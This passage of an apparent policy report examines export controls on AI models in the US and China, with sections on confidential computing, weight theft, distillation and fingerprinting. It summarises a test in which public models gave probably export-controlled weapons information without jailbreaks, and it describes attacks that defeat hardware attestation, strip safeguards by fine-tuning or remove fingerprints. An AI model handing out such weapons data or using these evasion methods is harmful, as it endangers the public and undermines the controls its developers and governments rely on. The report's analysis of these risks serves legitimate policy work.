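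The drafting of the bureau's November 2026 rule may be better evidence of whether it considers remote use an export. The rule is about Chinese companies that rent American chips in foreign data centres and, despite its title, does not regulate remote use of models. It requires a licence for shipping or transferring the chips when the parties know that the data centre will serve such customers, and it treats a later change in the chips' use as a new transfer. The bureau could have declared that logging in to a distant machine is an export, and its choice of a less direct method suggests that it does not believe remote use already is one. But Morrison Foerster notes that the bureau made "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier arrangements of this kind, so the bureau has not simply conceded the point.

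### The answers a model gives

Even if using a model remotely is not an export, a particular answer may be one. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues this under two sets of US rules. The Export Administration Regulations cover dual-use items. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and the technical data needed to design, build or operate them. Both define controlled information by what someone can do with it, regardless of its origin. On this argument, a usable schematic for a missile guidance system drawn by a model is controlled, just as one drawn by an engineer is.

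The Law Reform Institute, a research group, tested whether public models produce export-controlled information. With help from an expert who used to classify items for the State Department, it asked models from four leading US developers plain questions about several categories of weapons. Every model produced information that was probably controlled in at least one category. The testers used no jailbreaks, so a determined user might have got more. But nobody built anything from the answers, and a schematic that looks right to an expert may still not work.

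If a model's answer to a foreign user is an export, the user is the recipient and the exporter is presumably the company that built the model and opened it to the public. Just Security considers this the most defensible reading because the regulations assign that role to whoever has authority to "determine and control" what leaves the country. Civil liability is strict, so the government need not prove intent or carelessness, and a provider could be liable even for an answer that a user obtained by trickery.

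A provider might object that a company offering design software online does not become an exporter each time a foreign customer draws a part with it. The comparison is imperfect because a language model's customer may be asking for the engineering knowledge that a design software customer already has.

The exclusion for published information gives providers a better defence, since models learn largely from public text and often repeat it. According to Just Security, this defence will probably fail in some cases. A model can combine scattered facts into instructions that exist nowhere else. Some public sources count as published under the dual-use rules but not under ITAR, which recognises only certain channels, such as bookshops and libraries. A reply to one user is not published merely because anyone could have asked the same question.

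A provider cannot apply these rules answer by answer. Classifying a piece of technical information can take an expert hours, and whether sharing it needs a licence depends on who receives it. Sending it to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, while showing it to a South African in the United States may need one. A provider that sees only an account name and a network address does not know which case applies.

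A provider can reduce the risk most easily by refusing whole subjects. This would hit a foreign defence ministry hard, because its ordinary questions about radar, munitions and aircraft maintenance are close to what the rules protect. The ministry would keep its account but lose much of what it had bought. It would also struggle to tell whether the provider's lawyers or the exporting state had decided to refuse. When the Just Security article appeared, neither the State nor the Commerce Department had issued authoritative guidance, so the provider's lawyers had wide discretion.

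### Foreign staff

US law is clearest about employees, because the deemed-export rule covers them as well as visitors. Rozenshtein notes that a control on weights would therefore apply to AI company staff who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, including some of the researchers best able to repair a faulty safeguard. The June order also shut out Anthropic's foreign employees, but the Commerce Department exempted them for Mythos 5 two weeks later.

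Models that companies use internally raise the same difficulty more often. They may be stronger than the public versions and lack some of their safeguards, so they may give an engineer controlled information that the public versions would not. Universities and defence companies handle similar risks with technology control plans, which combine staff screening, access logs, training and audits. Just Security recommends that AI developers adopt them too.

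Export rules on staff can also affect a client abroad. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading of the June letter, foreign employees who maintain AI systems could need licences whether they work inside or outside the United States. A provider that runs a model in the client's capital usually wants to hire engineers there. If each engineer needed a US licence, Washington could slow the service by leaving applications unanswered, without restricting the model itself.

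### The legal theory of the June letter

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets the bureau tell a company that specific exports need a licence because military intelligence bodies in countries such as China and Russia might otherwise obtain them.

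Both powers apply to the export of an item. Lutnick named the models themselves as the item, which the department had never done before, as its earlier controls covered weights and source code. The statute defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of another product. A blueprint qualifies because a factory needs it to build the machine. The letter does not identify any product for which Fable 5 is necessary.

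The government's best argument probably relies on hacking tools, some of which are on the control list. Rozenshtein thinks a model's advice on making or using them could arguably count as technology. But this argument covers particular answers, and extending it to the whole model, which has many unrelated uses, would be a large step. The regulations' definition of technology does include the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces the word back to at least 1996, so it cannot have been written with anything like Fable 5 in mind.

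For the export, Lutnick treated API access as a release of the technology. The three advisory opinions support the opposite view, and the letter came with no published explanation of why the bureau had changed its position.

The letter's scope is also hard to defend. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in named countries, whereas Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear of diversion a factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds, regardless of use, "without precedent".

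Rozenshtein, who finds the government's authority plausible overall, suggests that the government could justify a general ban by arguing that if a model's safeguards do not work, any user anywhere could extract controlled information and pass it on, so only a general ban would be a reliable precaution. The order's legality would then depend on how serious the jailbreak was, and Anthropic's tests of the same tasks on other models would count against the government in court as well as in public.

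The theory remains untested because courts have had little opportunity to rule on it. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers. Lutnick then lifted the controls on June 30, which removed most of the harm the company alleged.

Other companies cannot tell how far the department's action extends. It may cover only models that can carry out serious cyberattacks, or it may treat any American company that offers AI to foreigners over the internet as an exporter. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could reduce the doubt by publishing technical criteria under ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for technologies without a permanent place on the list yet. Developers would then know before a launch whether they needed permission.

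The weakness of the legal case for the order did little to help the client, because Anthropic obeyed before any court had ruled on it. An order that a court might strike down after a year is nearly as useful to the exporting state as a legally sound one if the company obeys in the meantime.

### China's Announcement No. 48

China addresses the same questions through a published list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On October 16, 2026, its Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology jointly issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the list (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power.

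Most of this is still a draft. The ministry invited comments until November 15 and set no date for the final catalogue. But one duty in the announcement has been in force since the day of publication. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register the export with the ministry, giving the parties, destination, technology, intended use and expected price. This includes exports that had begun but were not complete. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and the ministry can add further cases by notice.

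The inclusion of foreign takeovers probably reflects the case of Manus, a Chinese company that developed an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself). In *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the journalist Rong Zhihui (荣, 2026) recounts how Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to the American company Meta for more than two billion dollars. Chinese authorities prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. Under the registration duty, the authorities would learn of such a sale before it happened.

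Registration is a lighter burden than licensing, and it doesn't seem to have stopped much. A week after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, reported in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) that two leading developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered and then published models and licensed them abroad. The article was meant to reassure readers that China was not closing itself off, so it would have been less likely to include companies that had trouble registering.

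The draft would ban the export of prohibited technologies and require a licence, which officials could refuse, to export restricted ones. The prohibited class includes models that provide services after training on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the class also includes agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence and core government work.

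Models trained on "important data", the next category down, are restricted. So is any model that meets one of three tests, as Rong sets them out:

- its training used at least 10^26 floating-point operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, meaning weights;
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

Whether a company needs a licence then depends on how it delivers the model. In answers that state television published on the day of the announcement, the ministry's spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to the outside (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). Serving a restricted model to foreigners through an API, an app or a website does not count as such a transfer, and neither does lightweight installation on users' own devices. Installing the model on machines abroad counts, but the company can get an automatic licence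 if those machines belong to its own overseas cloud.

The draft does not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. A company that wants to publish a restricted model would qualify for an automatic licence, which the ministry says will be granted more or less as soon as the company files.

The spokesperson mentioned only restricted models when exempting hosted services, so it is less certain that a company could offer foreigners API access to a prohibited model, even if the weights stayed in China.

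### Testing a model against the thresholds

Engineers estimate the computing power that went into training a model with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter, for a total of six. The formula counts only active parameters because in many large models, called mixtures of experts, each token passes through a small part of the network.

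Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released with open weights in 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters. Moonshot reports that 32 billion of them are active and that the model was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens of text. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12), or about 3 × 10^24 operations, which is 3 per cent of the Chinese threshold. The model also has half the parameters that would make it restricted.

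DeepSeek-V4-Pro is larger, at 1.6 trillion parameters, but still below the threshold of 10^26 training operations. If, for illustration, 50 billion of those parameters are active and DeepSeek trained the model on 30 trillion tokens, training took 9 × 10^24 operations, about a tenth of the threshold. To reach the threshold on the same text, the model would need some 560 billion active parameters, more than a third of its total. Mixture-of-experts models normally use a far smaller share, since they are designed to save computing power.

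The formula leaves out the computing power that developers spend on practice problems after the main training run, on generating artificial training text and on failed experiments. A regulator who included these would get a higher total, perhaps several times higher, so a company close to the threshold would want the final catalogue to specify how to count.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro appears to fail both numerical tests but meet the third, because Rong places it among the world's top ten models. It is still not restricted, because DeepSeek has published the complete weights under a licence that lets anyone use them, which puts the model in the public domain.

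Three other models have more than 2 trillion parameters. The same exclusion covers the published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, but Baidu has kept the weights of ERNIE 5.0 private. Under the draft, Baidu could continue serving ERNIE 5.0 from China to a foreign ministry, but it would need a licence to install the model in the ministry's own data centre.

Rank is an awkward test because it depends on what competitors release and on who does the ranking, whereas a model's size and training are settled before it goes on sale. A model might need a licence in March but not in September, after newer ones have pushed it out of the top ten. This suits a government that wants to restrict only the leading models, since the restriction expires as they age. The test also covers a small, efficient model that performs as well as a huge one. But a client starting to negotiate a local installation could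 not be sure whether the provider would need a licence by the end of the negotiations.

### Why a state might free the service and restrict the weights

Hosted access leaves the exporter with more power than any other form of delivery. A state that lets its companies sell hosted access freely, but requires them to seek permission before transferring weights, earns money from foreign clients while keeping power over them. China's draft largely follows this logic. It is lenient when the provider keeps custody of the weights, even abroad, and strict when the client would take custody.

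Publication is an exception to this pattern. Under the draft, a Chinese company that wanted to give a restricted model's weights to one foreign ministry would need a licence, which officials could refuse. If it published the same weights to the whole world, including that ministry, it would get a licence automatically. The draft therefore can't be meant to keep published models out of foreign hands. The Chinese ministry's stated aim is to support open-source development, which has already brought China influence abroad. Officials may also value the filing because it lets them learn which models are about to be released. They could later make the licence less automatic, but this would only restrict models that nobody had downloaded yet.

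The June order in the United States responded to a different danger. Keeping the weights at home prevents clients from copying a model, but a spy who gets past a hosted model's safeguards can still obtain attack code from it. A government worried about the model's output has to control who uses it, improve the safeguards or stop the service. China's draft reflects a similar worry about cyberattacks. It would prohibit the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, but it does not cover hosted use of restricted models.

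Urgency also shaped the American choice. Lutnick wanted a particular product off the market the same evening, and an "is informed" letter was the quickest tool he had. China's ministries spent months consulting companies about a list that would apply to all of them. Such a list would give a government less immediate power over a single provider than the letter did, but foreign clients would have a better idea of what they could expect to keep.

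Encrypted weights are the hardest case in both countries. US rules exempt technology that stays encrypted from sender to recipient, on conditions that include keeping it out of arms-embargoed countries. A model has to be decrypted to run, even if only inside the chip, so the exemption fits the transfer of the weights better than their use. In China, encrypted weights on a client's machines would count as a local deployment and so need a licence. But the spokesperson gave the provider's own cloud as one example of a deployment with "relatively controllable" risk, and a company could argue that a strongly encrypted deployment is another.

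The table applies US law as it has stood since November 19, 2026, and China's draft as it would apply to a restricted model.

| Form of delivery | United States | China (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Not an export under the bureau's advisory opinions, but the June letter required a licence; some answers may be controlled | No licence |
| Provider-run local instance | Sending the weights abroad is an export, usually without a licence since the repeal of 4E091; the chips may need one | Licence, automatic on the provider's own overseas cloud |
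| Encrypted weights | Exempt in transit if the conditions are met; unclear once the model runs | Licence, perhaps automatic if officials accept that the risk is controllable |
| Readable weights | An export, usually without a licence; barred for some countries, users and uses | Licence, which officials can refuse |
| Open-weight release | Outside the regulations once published | Automatic licence to publish; no control afterwards |

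## Protecting model weights on servers in another country

A chip normally has to read a model's weights to run it. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted numbers, but *Reconciling exports and sovereignty in the context of AI-enabled systems*, a Thales position paper by Addad, Blanchette and colleagues, describes it as best suited to small, simple models. A provider that installs a large model abroad therefore has to allow readable weights somewhere in the client's country. Confidential computing confines them to the protected parts of a few chips.

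### From encrypted file to running model

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes how a provider can run its model on machines that someone else owns. The process has five steps.

1. The provider encrypts the weights and writes a release policy, which lists the hardware and software it will accept.
2. The client's operator starts a confidential virtual machine, a walled-off computer within the computer. The processor encrypts its memory with a key that the operator's own software never holds. The graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that does most of the model's arithmetic, also starts in a protected mode.
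3. The processor calculates a hash of the software it has loaded. A hash is a short number that changes if anyone alters the software. The processor signs the hash with a secret that traces back to its manufacturer, and the GPU produces a signed report of its own.
4. A key server checks the signatures and compares the reports with the release policy.
5. If everything matches, the key server sends the decryption key into the protected memory. The virtual machine decrypts the weights there and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted connection.

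The provider has to know exactly what software it is trusting, which is hard when that software changes every week. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* outlines a solution the company was working on in 2025. Under this design, only a small program, the loader, handles readable weights, and the loader runs only code that several engineers have reviewed. Anthropic can then change the rest of the system often without putting the weights at risk.

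Protecting model weights with confidential computing slows models down less than it used to. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. A well-configured system lost about 1 to 3 per cent of its inference speed and 10 to 13 per cent of its training speed. Badly configured software lost 30 to 40 per cent. The arithmetic ran as fast as before, and the delay came from encrypting the data sent between chips. Both researchers work for a company that sells confidential computing, and they measured its effect on speed but did not test its security. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, also cites a small loss, under 7 per cent for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion.

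The protection available also depends on the age of the chips. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), NVIDIA's H100 leaves its own memory and its direct links to other GPUs unencrypted, while the next generation encrypts both. A client with older chips may therefore be unable to offer the protection a provider wants for a model that needs several GPUs.

### What refusing a key achieves

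If the provider refuses to issue a key, the refusal immediately affects a machine that is requesting one but not a machine that already has one. The provider's control therefore depends on how often the machine must request a key.

| Key arrangement | When a refusal stops the model | If the client disconnects the site |
|---|---|---|
| A new key at every start | At the next restart | The model runs until a restart or power failure |
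| A key that expires, for example after a day | When the key expires | The model stops when the key expires |
| A key stored on the site for offline use | Never, for the installed version | The model keeps running |

The key can expire on time because the provider also supplies the software in the protected memory and can write it to erase the key. The software needs a clock that the client cannot turn back. If each key lasts one day, the exporting state can stop a foreign ministry's model within a day by withholding the next key. The ministry cannot keep the model running by disconnecting the server, because the server would then receive no new key. But an ordinary network fault lasting more than a day would also stop the model, which few armed forces would accept.

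Providers have responded to that objection by selling products that keep working without a connection to the provider. Google Cloud executives Gupta and Haridas describe two in *Delivering a secure, open, and sovereign digital world*. Google Cloud Air-Gapped never connects to Google, so they say the company cannot shut down a customer's work remotely. Its customers include the German armed forces and Britain's Ministry of Defence. Under Google Cloud Dedicated, a local partner runs the site and can block Google's updates. If the connection to Google breaks, the system changes its keys and the partner can keep operating for up to 12 months.

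Google already offers its Gemini models on air-gapped sites, according to *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026). In November 2026 it announced plans to bring Gemini to Dedicated, its sovereign cloud, but gave no launch date. *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026) reports that the service can run for a year after being disconnected. That is long enough for most clients to test and install another model, so the exporting state would have almost no power to do sudden harm on such a site, though it could still withhold the next version.

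A smaller product gives the provider more control even when the site is disconnected. Cirrascale, an American cloud company, supplies Gemini on a single eight-GPU server that can run in the client's building with no outside connection. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, told VentureBeat (*Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, 2026) that the model is held only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. If anyone tampers with the protection, the server shuts down, records a violation and must be returned to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. New versions of Gemini arrive over a private connection or on a replacement server.

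These descriptions come from the product's seller. If they are accurate, the client may need the seller's help to reload the model after a power failure. A ministry that bought such a server to prevent a foreign party from cutting off its access would then depend on its own electricity supply and on the willingness of three American companies to help.

### Protection in both directions

The same barrier can hide the client's data from the provider. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) treats protecting the weights and protecting the client's data as independent uses, so one system can do either or both. Kerner's *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (2026) describes a service from the Canadian company Cohere that is meant to keep customers' data from both Cohere and the cloud company hosting the service. Abdullahi's *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini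 Test to Protect Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind tested one of its smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, behind a cryptographic barrier that protected the testers' confidential questions from Google and Google's weights from the testers.

The client is more exposed than the provider, however, because the provider usually writes the software that runs inside the barrier. NVIDIA lists a malicious software image from the model provider among the dangers its design does not cover. Attestation proves that the approved software is running, but not that it is harmless, so a client that wants to be sure its questions stay private has to inspect the code or have someone else do it. Cohere plans to publish the code of its service for this reason.

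Cohere's *Security Model* warns that an observer may still see the timing and size of requests and which model the customer is calling. For example, a sudden rise in a defence ministry's requests at three in the morning could be informative even if the observer cannot read them.

The operator of the machines can also stop the model at any time by cutting the power. If the provider holds the keys and a ministry runs the building, either can end the service, and they must cooperate to keep it running.

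Who runs the key server matters more than where it is located. Anthropic was exploring arrangements in which other parties check the code and run independent key servers. A provider that let the client's government run the only key server for the weights would give up the power to withhold the keys. Google's external key service lets customers or local partners keep encryption keys outside Google's infrastructure, but those keys protect the customer's data rather than the model weights.

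Chipmakers also have some control over whether a model can run. Cohere is Canadian, but its service relies on Intel's attestation service and NVIDIA's hardware, both American. A French ministry that bought from Cohere to avoid depending on Washington might be unable to restart its model if Intel stopped vouching for its processors. The United States has not used attestation this way, and off-switches in the chips are a separate matter. But a client counting the states that have a hold over its system should include the one where the chipmaker has its headquarters.

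### When the host state has the machines

Confidential computing was built mainly to protect customers who rent space in a large company's data centre from other tenants, hackers or a dishonest administrator. A host state that wants a foreign company's weights is much harder to defend against, because it can open the machine, take it to a laboratory and work on it for months.

In October 2025 researchers published an attack that requires physical access to this kind of hardware. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built their equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They obtained the secret that an Intel processor uses to prove its identity, which let them sign false reports, even though Intel's own checks rated the machine as fully up to date. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running work on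 an unprotected GPU. The attack takes about three minutes, according to press coverage quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The attacker must also control the machine's operating system, which a host state running its own server already does.

The researchers demonstrated the attack on software for cryptocurrency networks and on small AI applications, and did not steal a leading model's weights. But a key server that accepts a false report will send its key to an unprotected machine, whose owner can then read the weights. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence at the time that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory. This is only mildly reassuring, because a state that had used it would have strong reason to hide it.

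Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both say that physical attacks of this type are outside what the companies' products are meant to stop, and AMD says it plans no mitigation. Intel told the researchers that it could not fix existing processors with a software update. A lasting fix requires changing the encryption hardware inside the processor, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026), so a client's current servers will stay vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

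The fall in price from $170,000 to $1,000 received much of the attention. It matters if the thief is a dishonest technician, but hardly at all if the thief is a government, which could always have afforded the larger sum. For an exporter worried about a host state, it is more serious that the attack works on fully updated machines and that the makers do not regard it as their problem.

Some attacks can be carried out entirely in software, without physical access to the server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting a root secret this way from AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor. TDXRay (2026) is another such attack, which a malicious cloud operator can use against Intel's protection. Its discoverers notified Intel in November 2025, along with companies that publicly rely on confidential computing, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Chipmakers can sometimes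 fix such faults with updates, but the provider must then make sure the client installs them and refuse keys to machines that are out of date.

*TEE Anchor* points out that closely guarded data centres resist physical attacks better, because the attacker has to reach the machine. Several services have therefore begun to check where a processor is, or to accept only listed processors in places they trust. This works when the building belongs to a cloud company that the provider trusts. It does not help when the suspected attacker is the host state, because even an accurate list would only confirm that the machine is somewhere that state controls.

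A provider worried about theft of its weights can keep its own staff in the building, as it would in a provider-run local instance, or send only models it could tolerate losing. Tamper alarms like those on Cirrascale's server may also help, although no outsider has published a test of whether that server can withstand an attack by a well-funded laboratory.

A successful theft could stay hidden for years. The client would keep a readable copy of the weights while it went on requesting keys, installing new versions and paying its bills. The exporting state would not learn that it had lost the ability to stop the model until it tried.

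### Theft by intruders and insiders

Others besides the host state might steal the weights. The usual starting point for assessing these threats is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should defeat. The first level stops amateurs, and the third stops criminal groups and many insiders. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the top two, SL4 and SL5, as meant for attackers ranging from state-sponsored groups to the most capable nation-states.

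For SL4 and SL5, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing where it is available, on the conditions that the protected environment resists physical attacks, that the key is created and kept inside it, and that auditors have checked and signed the code. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks such as TEE.fail from what their products cover, so a server with their current processors cannot meet the first condition without physical security at the site. A provider can arrange that security at home, but in a hostile host state it would be relying on the state likely to steal the weights to protect them.

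Companies have adopted part of RAND's programme. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorise certain kinds of access and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic designed these controls to stop criminals and most other attackers, but not the most sophisticated insiders and states. A few weeks later it wrote that it still relied on its computing suppliers for the physical security of data centres. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still described confidential computing as something that laboratories and governments "could turn to", which suggests that it was not yet standard practice for protecting weights.

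Insiders are hard to defend against because some of them need the access that the system denies everyone else. An employee who can change the policy for releasing keys can approve a machine that should never receive one, and NVIDIA acknowledges that its design offers no protection against a compromised key administrator. Mistakes can also expose the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an insecure backup, which exposes them no matter how well the running copy is protected. A provider with sites in thirty countries has more administrators and more backups than one that keeps its model in its home country.

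### How long the weights take to leave

A limit on outgoing traffic is one of the simpler defences against an intruder, because the weights of a large model take up a lot of space while its answers are short. Take a model with 2 trillion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, or one byte:

2 × 10^12 parameters × 1 byte = 2 × 10^12 bytes = 2,000 gigabytes

If the site's connection allows 10 gigabytes out a day, copying out a whole 2,000-gigabyte model would take 200 days. Different assumptions would change this figure a great deal.

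| How the weights leave | Time |
|---|---|
| One link capped at 10 gigabytes a day | 200 days |
| The same link, after the thief compresses each parameter to 4 bits | 100 days |
| Twenty servers, each with its own 10-gigabyte allowance | 10 days |
| One uncapped link at 1 gigabit a second | About 4.5 hours |

The cap would hardly affect an honest client. A token takes up about four bytes of text, so a cap of 10 gigabytes a day allows about 2.5 billion tokens, more than one person could read in a working lifetime. Images and video would use up the allowance faster. The provider has to apply the cap to the whole site, as the third row of the table shows, and watch for a steady flow just under it.

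The bandwidth cap gives almost no protection against the host state, because the encrypted weights are already on disks in its territory and it lacks only the key. A typical encryption key is 32 bytes long, so it would pass through the capped link in less than a thousandth of a second, and it might not need to pass through the link at all.

*Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) notes that revoking access can cut off future updates and keys but cannot recall weights that someone has already extracted. Anyone who has those weights can also remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning.

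### Copying a model by asking it questions

A client can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights by distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's answers. The provider's encryption does not prevent this, because the client gets the answers by using the system as its contract allows, although the contract does not allow training on them.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, Google reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to copy Gemini's reasoning. These figures are the companies' own counts of queries, and are little evidence of how much the copiers' models improved as a result.

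A traffic cap does not stop a model's answers from leaving in bulk. If Claude's answers averaged 1,000 tokens, the text of 16 million answers would come to 64 gigabytes. The capped link in the previous example could carry that text in under a week, but would need 200 days to carry the weights.

Addad and colleagues recommend watching for abnormal patterns of questions and giving less detail in the answers. Anthropic could count exchanges because it ran the model and could see the accounts. A provider that has promised its foreign client complete privacy cannot do this, and on an air-gapped site it would not know how many questions the client had asked. It could instead put the monitoring inside the protected environment. Anthropic has raised the possibility of running the model only if a safety classifier approves each request, and a provider could use a similar check against distillation.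 The client would then have to accept a foreign provider's monitoring software on its machines, although the software would be automated and report to nobody.

A distilled copy is usually weaker than the original, but a defence ministry may not need the original's full capability. If the ministry uses the model for four or five well-defined tasks, it could collect the model's answers during a year of normal work and use them to train a smaller model that does those tasks adequately. It would then have a substitute before any dispute began, which undermines the third premise of the argument for lasting control.

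### Tying weights to one machine

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) argues that hardware protection alone is inadequate once a provider distributes a valuable model, because a working copy can still leave the protected hardware. It proposes supplementing the hardware protection with a lock within the model itself, so that a stolen copy is of little use to anyone without the key.

Other designs tie the lock to a device. In one, called HPNN, the model works correctly only with a secret stored in the chip. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* recounts that later researchers recovered information about the secret by studying the locked model and its outputs, without reading it from the chip. A thief may therefore be able to defeat the lock even if the secret cannot be read from the chip.

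*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes licensing weights to a single device, such as a phone or a personal computer, so that the owner cannot move them to another. Its authors believe that this use of trusted hardware is new. Such a licence could stop an ordinary customer from sharing a model with friends. But an exporter trying to restrict a state would be relying on the same type of protected hardware that physical attacks have already defeated. No published test shows that this kind of lock can secure a model with trillions of parameters.

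*Toward Secure AI at the Edge* distinguishes an attacker who copies the locked model from one who recovers usable weights and one who only keeps querying the device. A lock thwarts the first and may slow the second, but even a perfect lock does not stop the third. A ministry that wants to go on using a model after a dispute with the exporting state can often keep querying it, as long as its machine stays on.

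### Identifying a leaked copy

A provider that cannot prevent a leak may still want to know who was responsible. A watermark is an identifying mark that the owner adds to a model. One early method, by Uchida and colleagues, hides ownership information in the weights. Another, by Adi and colleagues, trains the model to give a distinctive answer to a secret question, so the owner can test a suspicious model without seeing its weights. Marks of this second type are often called fingerprints. A provider that gives each client a copy with different secret questions can tell which copy leaked.

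It needs many such questions, because each one it uses in public can't be relied on in the next case. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery et al., 2025) showed that 24,576 fingerprints could be put into Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, without making it less useful. The fingerprints also survived ordinary fine-tuning, but resisting a thief who tries to remove or hide them is harder. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery et al., 2025) describes attacks on ten recent fingerprinting methods that defeated the ownership check while the models remained useful.

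In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online under another name. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older Mistral model, and that the copy carried a watermark. Mistral knew what had leaked and roughly how, but anyone could still download it.

A fingerprint is most useful against a thief who sells the stolen model or offers it to the public, because the provider can then ask the model the secret questions. A foreign defence ministry would have no reason to sell or release its copy. If it runs the copy on a closed network, the provider cannot question it, and the exporting state may never learn that the copy exists.

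## Control through the chips that run the model

A client with readable weights still needs chips every time it runs the model. Weights are easy to copy, but only a few companies can manufacture advanced chips. A state that controls the supply of chips can therefore limit the use of models it cannot otherwise control, including open-weight models from a rival country.

US law covers much of that supply, even though factories in Taiwan make most of the chips. The foreign direct product rule extends US export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology or software. Morrison Foerster notes that the version of this rule for advanced chips still applies to every destination.

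Controlling the supply of chips gives the exporting state more leverage over a client that trains models than over one that only runs them. The 2-trillion-parameter model from the earlier example occupies 2,000 gigabytes. An H100, NVIDIA's leading AI chip in 2023, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them can hold the weights. A ministry would probably use 32, in four servers of eight, to leave room for the text the model is processing. Training a model of that size takes thousands of chips.

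The exporting state's control also weakens after delivery. Unless someone has built a control into it, an ordinary chip can be started without anyone's permission and keeps working until it breaks. Suppose the ministry bought 40 chips, needs 32, and loses 5 per cent of them a year to faults. After four years it would still have about 33, so the exporting state could not have stopped the model in that time by refusing to sell replacements.

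### The data-centre rule of November 2026

The US rule of November 19, 2026 targets Chinese companies that cannot buy American chips and rent them abroad instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it.

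The rule requires a licence to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a country, if the sender knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by not asking how the chips will be used.

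More than 20 countries are on the embargo list, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The restriction applies wherever the data centre is, although Johnson describes it as applying to data centres in those countries. It covers a data centre in Norway, for example, if the centre rents enough computing power to a company from Shanghai or to that company's Norwegian subsidiary. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, because the Bureau of Industry and Security does not consider them a comparable threat.

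Later changes of use also need a licence. Suppose a Norwegian company buys 2,000 H100s to serve local banks and two years later rents 800 of them to the company from Shanghai. The Norwegian company needs a licence for the new use, although no chip has moved. If it had sold the chips to another operator in the meantime, the new owner would need the licence, even though it took no part in the original export. Building the chips into a larger foreign-made machine does not remove the requirement. US export law often ignores a small share of American parts in a foreign product, but Morrison Foerster explains that this allowance does not apply here.

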